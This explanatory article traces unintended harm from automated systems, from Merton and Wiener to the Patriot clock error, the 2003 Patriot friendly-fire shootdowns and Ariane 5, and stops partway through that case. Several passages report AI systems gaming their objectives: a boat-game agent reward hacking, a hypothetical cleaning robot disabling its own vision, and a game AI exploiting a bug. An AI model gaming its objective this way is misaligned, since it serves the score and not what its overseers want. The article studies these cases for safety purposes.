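# Unintended Consequences of Automated Systems: Cases from Missile Guidance to Learned AI, and Why They Are Hard to Predict

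## What counts as an unintended consequence of an automated system

An unintended consequence of an automated system is an effect that the people who designed and ran the system did not aim for. Such effects can be welcome, but safety research deals with the harmful ones. An automated system is a machine or program that senses, decides or acts without a person choosing each step. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, stock-trading programs and driverless taxis. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2016 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reserves "automated" for machines that follow fixed rules and "autonomous" for those that select actions after assessing their surroundings. The wider sense of "automated" is more useful for studying accidents because both kinds of machine can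 cause unintended harm.

Whether a consequence is unintended depends on what the designers were trying to achieve. Engineers build weapons to cause harm, so UNIDIR counts that harm as an accident only if it affects people nobody meant to hurt or happens at a time or place nobody intended.

### From Merton to the 2016 definition

The study of unintended consequences began in sociology. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, meaning action people take deliberately and for a reason. According to *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015), sociologists almost unanimously credit the article with opening the debate. Merton wanted to know what keeps people from predicting the results of their actions. One cause is ignorance, because people act on partial knowledge,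 often without the time to get more. Another is error, as when someone assumes that a method that worked before will work again. Merton also described the "imperious immediacy" of interests, where a person wants the immediate result so much that he doesn't consider the others. Basic values can have the same effect, when people do what their values demand and disregard what follows. Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself by changing the behaviour of the people it concerns. Mica's list of the causes also includes complexity.

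People who act out of ignorance or error could not foresee the consequences, but someone driven by an immediate interest may have had the knowledge to foresee them and not used it. "Unanticipated" also differs from "unintended". The side effects listed on a medicine's leaflet are unintended, but the manufacturer anticipates all of them.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), discussed this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make. But a machine that works much faster than its operators can finish its task before they understand what it is doing, and by then their criticism is useless. Correction also requires information. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose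 muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

The other half of Wiener's argument is about the purpose given to the machine. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the program doesn't account for whether the bottles will sell. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

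Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs at IBM. They used the record of earlier games to adjust the weights they gave to features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History). He argued that a machine has no will, that only what someone put in comes out, except in rare malfunctions, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel was right that machines of that time had no will, but his reply bears more on who is to blame for a harm than on whether it occurs. The harm in the bottle factory example does not require a machine with a will, because a result can follow strictly from the rules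 and still surprise their author if nobody worked it out in time.

By 2016 learning programs had spread to image recognition and experimental cars, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered researchers a definition. An accident happens when a designer has some objective or task in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system that results produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example:

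- The designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. Nobody has time to answer questions about every object, and the robot may throw out a lost phone with the candy wrappers.
- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

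*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda, and UNIDIR quoted its definition the same year. The paper remains influential, though later authors have disputed what its definition includes and omits.

### Specifications, parts and systems

A specification is a statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. These conditions, for which engineers designed and tested the system, are called its operating conditions. Wiener's factory owner had a bad specification.

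Engineers therefore make two separate checks. Verification shows that a product conforms to its requirements, according to NASA's systems engineering handbook. Validation checks that the requirements describe the product its users need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", questions that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The bottle factory passes verification but fails validation. A pass also holds only for the use the engineers had in mind. NASA tells its engineers to verify and validate a reused product again for its new application, and not to rely on its record in the original one.

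Checking each part of a system is not enough, because parts that all meet their specifications can still cause harm together. Suppose a house has an older gas boiler that draws its air from the room and sends its fumes up a chimney. If the casing cracks and carbon monoxide leaks out, that is a component failure, because a part no longer does what its specification requires. But suppose the casing is sound, and the owner fits draught-proof windows and a powerful extractor fan controlled by a humidity sensor. If the fan starts while the boiler is burning, air has no other way in, so it comes down the chimney and brings the fumes with it. The family breathes carbon monoxide even though the boiler, fan, sensor and windows all meet their specifications. Harm that arises from the interaction of parts is called a system accident. Better parts would not prevent this one, and a stronger fan would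 make it worse.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that software makes such accidents more common. She told the trade magazine *Control* that they increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". In her book, quoted in the essay *System safety* (2018), she proposes treating safety as a problem of control instead of reliability. In the house, that would mean a switch that keeps the fan off while the boiler burns.

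*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) instead uses the criterion that the operators cannot understand the events as they unfold. This criterion comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents holds that some systems will inevitably produce accidents. It and Leveson's criterion usually identify the same events, but Leveson's is easier to apply afterwards, because an investigator can test parts more readily than reconstruct what an operator understood.

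Perrow's theory depends on tight coupling, which means that a system's parts affect one another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. UNIDIR describes it as the absence of any slack or buffer between two items. The house is fairly loosely coupled, since an alarm can give the family time to open a window. But suppose the owner installs two alarms and wires both to the same circuit. One tripped breaker would then disable both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

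### Misuse and misaligned goals

Deliberate misuse is not an unintended consequence, because someone intends the harm. *AI Accidents*, a policy brief by Arnold and Toner (2021) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise separates drone attacks from unintended disasters. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in 8. That figure is a rough guide, since the database holds only reported incidents and Williams and Yampolskiy classified them themselves. In two of the eight, as described, no person set out to do harm, and the software itself was classed as the malicious party. One involved a computer opponent in a video game that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other involved Wikipedia editing bots that made competing edits.

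That choice leads to a harder distinction, between misaligned goals and harmful errors that follow no consistent pattern. A misaligned goal is an aim that an AI system consistently pursues but its developers did not intend. Researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same task and measure its error incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variation between runs rather than from the same mistake made each time. High incoherence is evidence against the idea that one fixed wrong aim explains the errors.

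A program that learned to play a boating video game earned points in a way nobody wanted, setting the boat on fire. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues count reward hacking as an accident, and Arnold and Toner classify the boat case the same way. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify the same behaviour as misalignment, which they describe as systems working exactly as programmed while pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted. They list accidents separately, as something that makes every other kind of risk worse.

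There are arguments for both classifications. One is that the fault lies in the specification, as it did in the bottle factory, because people chose the score and the program had no aim beyond it. Williams and Yampolskiy say such a program is "simply doing what was specified". The other is that what the program maximises differs from what its designers want, and a more capable program would widen this gap by maximising the score more effectively. Williams and Yampolskiy accept this too and call the gap the alignment problem. Grey and Segerie concede that their categories overlap.

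The burning boat is an unintended consequence under either label. It also reveals a misaligned goal only if the program would keep pursuing the same unwanted end in other environments, and the score in one game is not enough to establish that.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Officials and companies often call an accident unforeseeable. The word can cover three different situations, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

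Sometimes nobody involved foresaw the failure. To establish that, an investigator needs a record of what the designers and operators believed beforehand. Even if they didn't foresee the failure, they may have been able to. The householder with the new fan may not have known about the danger, but gas fitters know it well and test for it by running the fan while the boiler is burning.

The claim that nobody *could* have foreseen a failure is much stronger than the claim that nobody did, because it concerns what the methods of the time could have revealed with reasonable effort. Williams and Yampolskiy give a possible example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of the system they control while running it. During long quiet periods, the incoming signal held too little information to determine the model's parameters, so they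 drifted until the controller began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied a richer signal, which corrected the model, and the oscillation stopped. Williams and Yampolskiy say designers had no way to predict this "bursting" because it appeared only when a controller ran the real system. Even if they are right, engineers could expect bursting in later controllers once they had explained the mechanism.

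In the remaining situation, somebody foresaw the failure but nobody acted. Arnold and Toner note that in some past accidents, people dismissed known risks or failed to make obvious fixes. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, give the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. But Uber was testing an unfinished product on public roads, and Raji and Dobbe write that such products "were *expected* to fail". Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

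Raji and Dobbe use the case to criticize the 2016 definition, under which an accident is a departure from what the designer intended and expected. The criticism is largely fair. Amodei and colleagues do mention careless training and implementation errors, but none of their five research problems concerns whether a manager watches the test drivers. Nobody at Uber predicted that particular collision in Tempe, but the company expected its cars to make mistakes, and that was enough to justify closer supervision. As in this case, disputes over whether a disaster was foreseeable are often about how specific the prediction had to be.

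### What training changes

A learned system is an automated system whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Its developers usually still write a rule for scoring its answers, but that rule is a poor substitute for a specification. For the task of finding photos that contain cats, Arnold and Toner suggest the rule "minimize the number of photos incorrectly labeled as 'cat'". A program that never answers "cat" fully satisfies this rule as written. A better rule would also count missed cats, but it would still not define a cat, which the system learns from its examples.

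This makes a learned system harder to verify. Engineers can measure how often it is right on test photos, but they have no complete written statement of correct behaviour to check it against. Its operating conditions are also partly unwritten, because they depend on what the training data happened to contain. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app that screens for skin cancer and does very well in its developer's field tests. Years later, public health researchers notice a sharp rise in late-stage diagnoses among Black patients. The developer had trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and it was much less accurate on dark skin.

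## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a mobile air defence system that the US Army has used since the early 1980s. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and knew what conditions they were designing for. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes these as Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph), and a battery that would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. The Army used Patriots in very different conditions in two wars with Iraq, and they failed in opposite ways. In 1991 a battery did not fire at an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

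### The range gate and the clock

On 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery was protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, when Iraq launched a Scud, a short-range ballistic missile. The battery did not engage it, and the Scud hit an Army barracks. The strike killed 28 people and wounded 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted*, which draws on Army documents that the Associated Press obtained. The battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker. He saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the base and could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it.

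A Patriot radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of detection to calculate where a Scud should appear next. The system then processes echoes only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. It treats an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud and filters out everything else, including the real missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

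The calculation needed the time in seconds, but the Patriot's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, so the program multiplied the count by 0.1. The number 0.1 has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary expansion begins 0.000110011 and repeats without end. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the program used a shortened value of 0.1.

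The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out from the published errors that the program kept 23 digits after the binary point. With 23 digits, a computer can represent only multiples of 1/8,388,608. One tenth of 8,388,608 is 838,860.8, and cutting the number short drops the final 0.8. The stored value is therefore too small by 0.8 parts in 838,860.8, which is one part in 1,048,576, or 2⁻²⁰:

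stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

Every time that the program calculated with this value was too small by the same proportion, about one ten-thousandth of one percent. Over a few hours this hardly matters. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, or 360,000 seconds, and the error was

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far such errors move the range gate off its target. The right-hand column below gives the same calculation for a missile travelling at 3,750 mph.

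| Hours running | Error in seconds | Shift according to GAO | Shift at 3,750 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 276 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 m | 414 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 576 m |

The two columns differ because GAO's report is not quite consistent about the Scud's speed. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere the report gives the speed as about Mach 5, or 3,750 mph, which is 1,676 metres per second.

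The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent or more. Measurements from Israel indicated a 20 percent shift after eight hours. If that 20 percent was 55 metres, the gate was about 275 metres long, and the system would lose a target after a shift of about 137 metres. By 100 hours, the shift was four or five times that at either speed.

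### Why the error did not cancel

Skeel noticed that this arithmetic does not explain the failure. To track a missile, a computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the system was switched on. If the recorded times of both pulses are too small by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error.

Suppose two pulses go out one second apart after 100 hours of operation. The true times are 360,000 and 360,001 seconds, and the program calculates 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. Both are wrong by about a third of a second, but the difference between them is correct to within a millionth of a second.

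Skeel later learned why the errors had not cancelled. The program was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to handle the speed of ballistic missiles. At least once they added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer could then subtract a crude time from an accurate one. In the example above, it would calculate 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds for an interval of one second, and would look for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

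Skeel does not name his informants, but his account explains why the total running time mattered, which GAO's does not. In his account, either the old conversion or the new one would have been harmless if the programmers had used it everywhere. The error came from using both at once, so the case resembles a system accident inside a single program. The clock counted correctly, and the new subroutine was better than the calculation it replaced, so testing the subroutine by itself would not have revealed the problem.

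In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) considers a question from another engineer, Martyn Thomas, about why the designers measured time from start-up. If they had measured it from the beginning of the current radar scan, for example, the numbers would have stayed small, and so would the error. Ladkin concludes that either a suitable kind of number or a suitable starting point for the clock would have been enough. He assumes that the battery fired an interceptor and missed, whereas GAO found that it never engaged, but his argument about the clock holds in both cases.

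Ladkin also points out that GAO does not say whether the system's requirements limited its running time, which affects where the fault lies. If there was a limit of, say, 14 hours, the program may have met its specification and the battery was operating outside it. If there was no limit, the program was defective from the start of its use against Scuds. GAO says only that nobody expected a Patriot to run continuously for long periods.

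### The fortnight before the attack

The Army received evidence of the problem from Israel two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in device to record its own performance. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders decided against them because they thought a recorder might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders and gave the results to the Army. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received the data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours.

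The remedy was to restart the Patriot, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. US commanders had been very anxious to avoid such a shutdown.

The Project Office confirmed the loss of accuracy, quickly corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But its officials considered the Israeli case atypical, because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They never used the data to calculate when a battery would stop working, though the calculation is short. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20 percent in eight hours is 2.5 percent an hour, and it reaches the critical 50 percent after 20 hours.

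On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that a software change was on its way, but it did not say how long a run had to be to cause the problem. Officials told GAO that they saw no need for more detail because they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last started it on about the day the message went out. If the message had mentioned 20 hours, they would have known to restart the system the next day.

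The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. The Seattle Times reported that the tape had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, which is compatible with GAO's date for Dhahran. The two sources disagree about the warning. The newspaper, which wrote earlier, reported that the Army sent operators no alert, because technicians considered the problem minor compared with others they were working on. GAO interviewed the officials responsible and gives the date and content of the message, so its account is more credible. But the message was too vague to be much help to a crew deciding when to restart its computer.

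The Army's investigators were less certain about the cause than most later accounts are. They concluded that the software was the most likely explanation, but that nobody would ever know the exact reason for the failure. They presumably had no recording of the battery computer's calculations, because US commanders had not used the recorders.

A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. The Army credited Patriots with shooting down nearly every Scud that Iraq fired, but others doubted whether they could hit Scuds at all, as Skeel noted. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the long public dispute that followed, between two official Army studies and an analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The clock error can explain why Alpha Battery did not fire, but not whether an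 interceptor would have stopped this Scud.

### Automatic fire in a crowded sky

By 2003 the Army relied on the Patriot mainly as a defence against ballistic missiles, and this changed the crew's job. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

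The manufacturer had adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode. But an engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, so crews used it against Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results. Hawley, who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and that success made the Army complacent.

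The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriots engaged all nine, eight with certain success and one with probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days.

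The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles, more than 4,000 to one, explains much of what went wrong. At that ratio, a system that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. The Patriot's two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties amount to about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of these, or 18 percent, were friendly. The Board concluded that the Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war.

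### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), is detailed enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight towards them. The control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew does not see the aircraft itself or much of the evidence. Their remaining check was IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. The crew received no reply and had about one minute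 to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard a friendly aircraft.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and missing IFF reply. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, covering only the weapons Iraq was known to have.

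The transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely reason was a power supply failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Crews had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but they could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

Other safeguards were missing on the ground. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The missing equipment may also be why they had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the absence of these codes among the causes, although loading them would not have helped if the transponder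 had no power at all. The late shipment may therefore have led to a common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables more than one safeguard.

Sources differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which would include the interceptor's flight. The inquiry's figure of one minute is probably the best, since the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder. Waiting a little longer might have prevented the shootdown, because the inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path would then have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

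The American and British authorities both found that the crew had followed the rules. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side, including the rules of engagement. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more informative because, although a broken transponder explains why this aircraft was in danger, transponders fail regularly. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had already performed badly in many exercises.

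Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and prominent critic of the Patriot's record in 1991, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was not flying. That is true, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew thought they were firing at a missile.

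### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted every target checked again before a launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire until someone returns it to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor was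 a new type that switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found White's aircraft, and the interceptor destroyed it.

Hawley thinks that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The new precaution depended on his remembering the mode. The order "ready" would have had the effect he intended in semi-automatic mode, where a person still had to decide whether to fire, but in automatic mode it removed the last obstacle to firing. Apart from the false track, the equipment worked as designed, and the launch resulted from the combination of the automatic mode, the standby rule and an ordinary command.

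The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary released by Central Command. In this account, one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and informed the command post, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

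In both accounts, the command post's order led to the launch, but the accounts differ on what the order was meant to do. Hawley, who had led the Army's own study of human error in the shoot-downs, explains in his account how the precaution failed. However, he published it 14 years after the event, and it can't be checked against Central Command's summary, which doesn't explain the misidentification. The summary adds that a second report gave the operators false reassurance. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same classification rules can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought.

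Opinions about blame also differed. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His view may be too generous, because NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify them.

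The Air Force, which had authority over the Patriots, then banned their crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this in effect took the Patriots out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the ban.

### What an operator can be expected to notice

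The investigations commonly found that training was poor. In a July 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers who control Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and wrote that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

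In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how anyone could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley's team traced the problem beyond the crews themselves to how the system had been developed and how its crews were trained and staffed. Operational tests had shown for years that the Patriot sometimes misclassified its targets, but the developers did not fully correct this or cover it in training. They relied on operators to catch the errors, and nobody tested whether operators could. The Army also taught its crews to trust the system without question and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

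Hawley concludes from this that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even if the rules require human control, in practice this can mean little more than that a person is sitting at the console. The Tornado's destruction fits this description fairly well. The crew had one minute to decide, based on the computer's classification and an unanswered IFF signal, and nothing in their training had prepared them to suspect a false alarm.

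Better training would have helped, but only to a degree. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the limits of training in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch for the machine's errors, which people do badly when almost nothing happens, and take over in an emergency, which requires skills that fade without practice. Like Wiener, Bainbridge saw that people cannot check a much faster machine's decisions in time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

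In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had applied this kind of research to air defence and warned against relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. Years later, an officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The wider dispute over whether these disasters were foreseeable is partly about how much weight to give such a general warning.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic about supervision. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for people who supervise such a system, and he thought it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. The Defense Science Board was more hopeful and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The two positions overlap, since Hawley also wanted people to make the firing decisions. But more control only helps operators who have the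 time and information to use it. Hawley accepts that they would have neither against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that a high degree of automation is then necessary.

After 2003, the Army modified the software, added more oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team observed crews using the new software in an operational test in 2006. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. An Army evaluation found that the new version required more of operators than the existing training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

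In a similar accident with a different weapon, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a command investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed over a long period.

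## The loss of Ariane 5 on its first flight, 1996

Like the Patriot at Dhahran, the Ariane 5 rocket ran software that engineers had written for other conditions, those of its predecessor, Ariane 4. The first Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It flew normally for about 30 seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded about 4 km above the ground.

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up an independent inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board published *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) within seven weeks of the launch. The board had far better evidence than the Army's investigators at Dhahran. Searchers had found both guidance units in the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the board read the units' memories, examined the code and reproduced the failure in a simulation. It considered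 the technical causes proven beyond reasonable doubt.

### From the alignment program to the break-up

A rocket's main computer needs data on which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving in order to steer it. On Ariane 5, this data came from an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The main computer used the data to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. Both ran all the time, and if the active one failed, the main computer would switch to the standby.

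Each unit has to be aligned before launch. An alignment program uses gravity and the Earth's rotation to work out which way is down and which way is north. It is designed for a rocket that is standing still, so after lift-off it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error and its results are meaningless. Even so, on Ariane 5 it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight.

The program kept running after the unit entered flight mode because of a requirement from more than ten years earlier. If someone stopped the countdown of an earlier Ariane in the last few seconds, realigning the unit would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the program run for 50 seconds in flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and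 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have the same software. The board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The failure then unfolded in under three seconds. The times below count from the ignition of the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off.

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment program used this velocity to calculate a number called the horizontal bias, an indicator of its own precision, and the number grew much larger than it ever had on Ariane 4.
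2. The program tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value did not fit, and the computer raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the computer in the standby unit shut down in response to the exception.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the computer in the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped.
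5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its failure, and the main computer processed this as flight data.
6. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the main computer swung the nozzles of the two solid boosters, and then that of the main engine, as far as they would go.
7. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At 39 seconds the force of the air began to tear the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as its designers intended.

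### A guidance unit that met its specification

The specification required the unit's computer to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing a record of the circumstances and stopping its processor. Both units did this. The Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions to handle a number that is too large, but these take processor time, and the project had set a target of at most 80 percent of the computer's capacity. The developers therefore analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of causing this error. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or far below its maximum. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, whose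 trajectory kept the horizontal bias well within the limit during the first 40 seconds.

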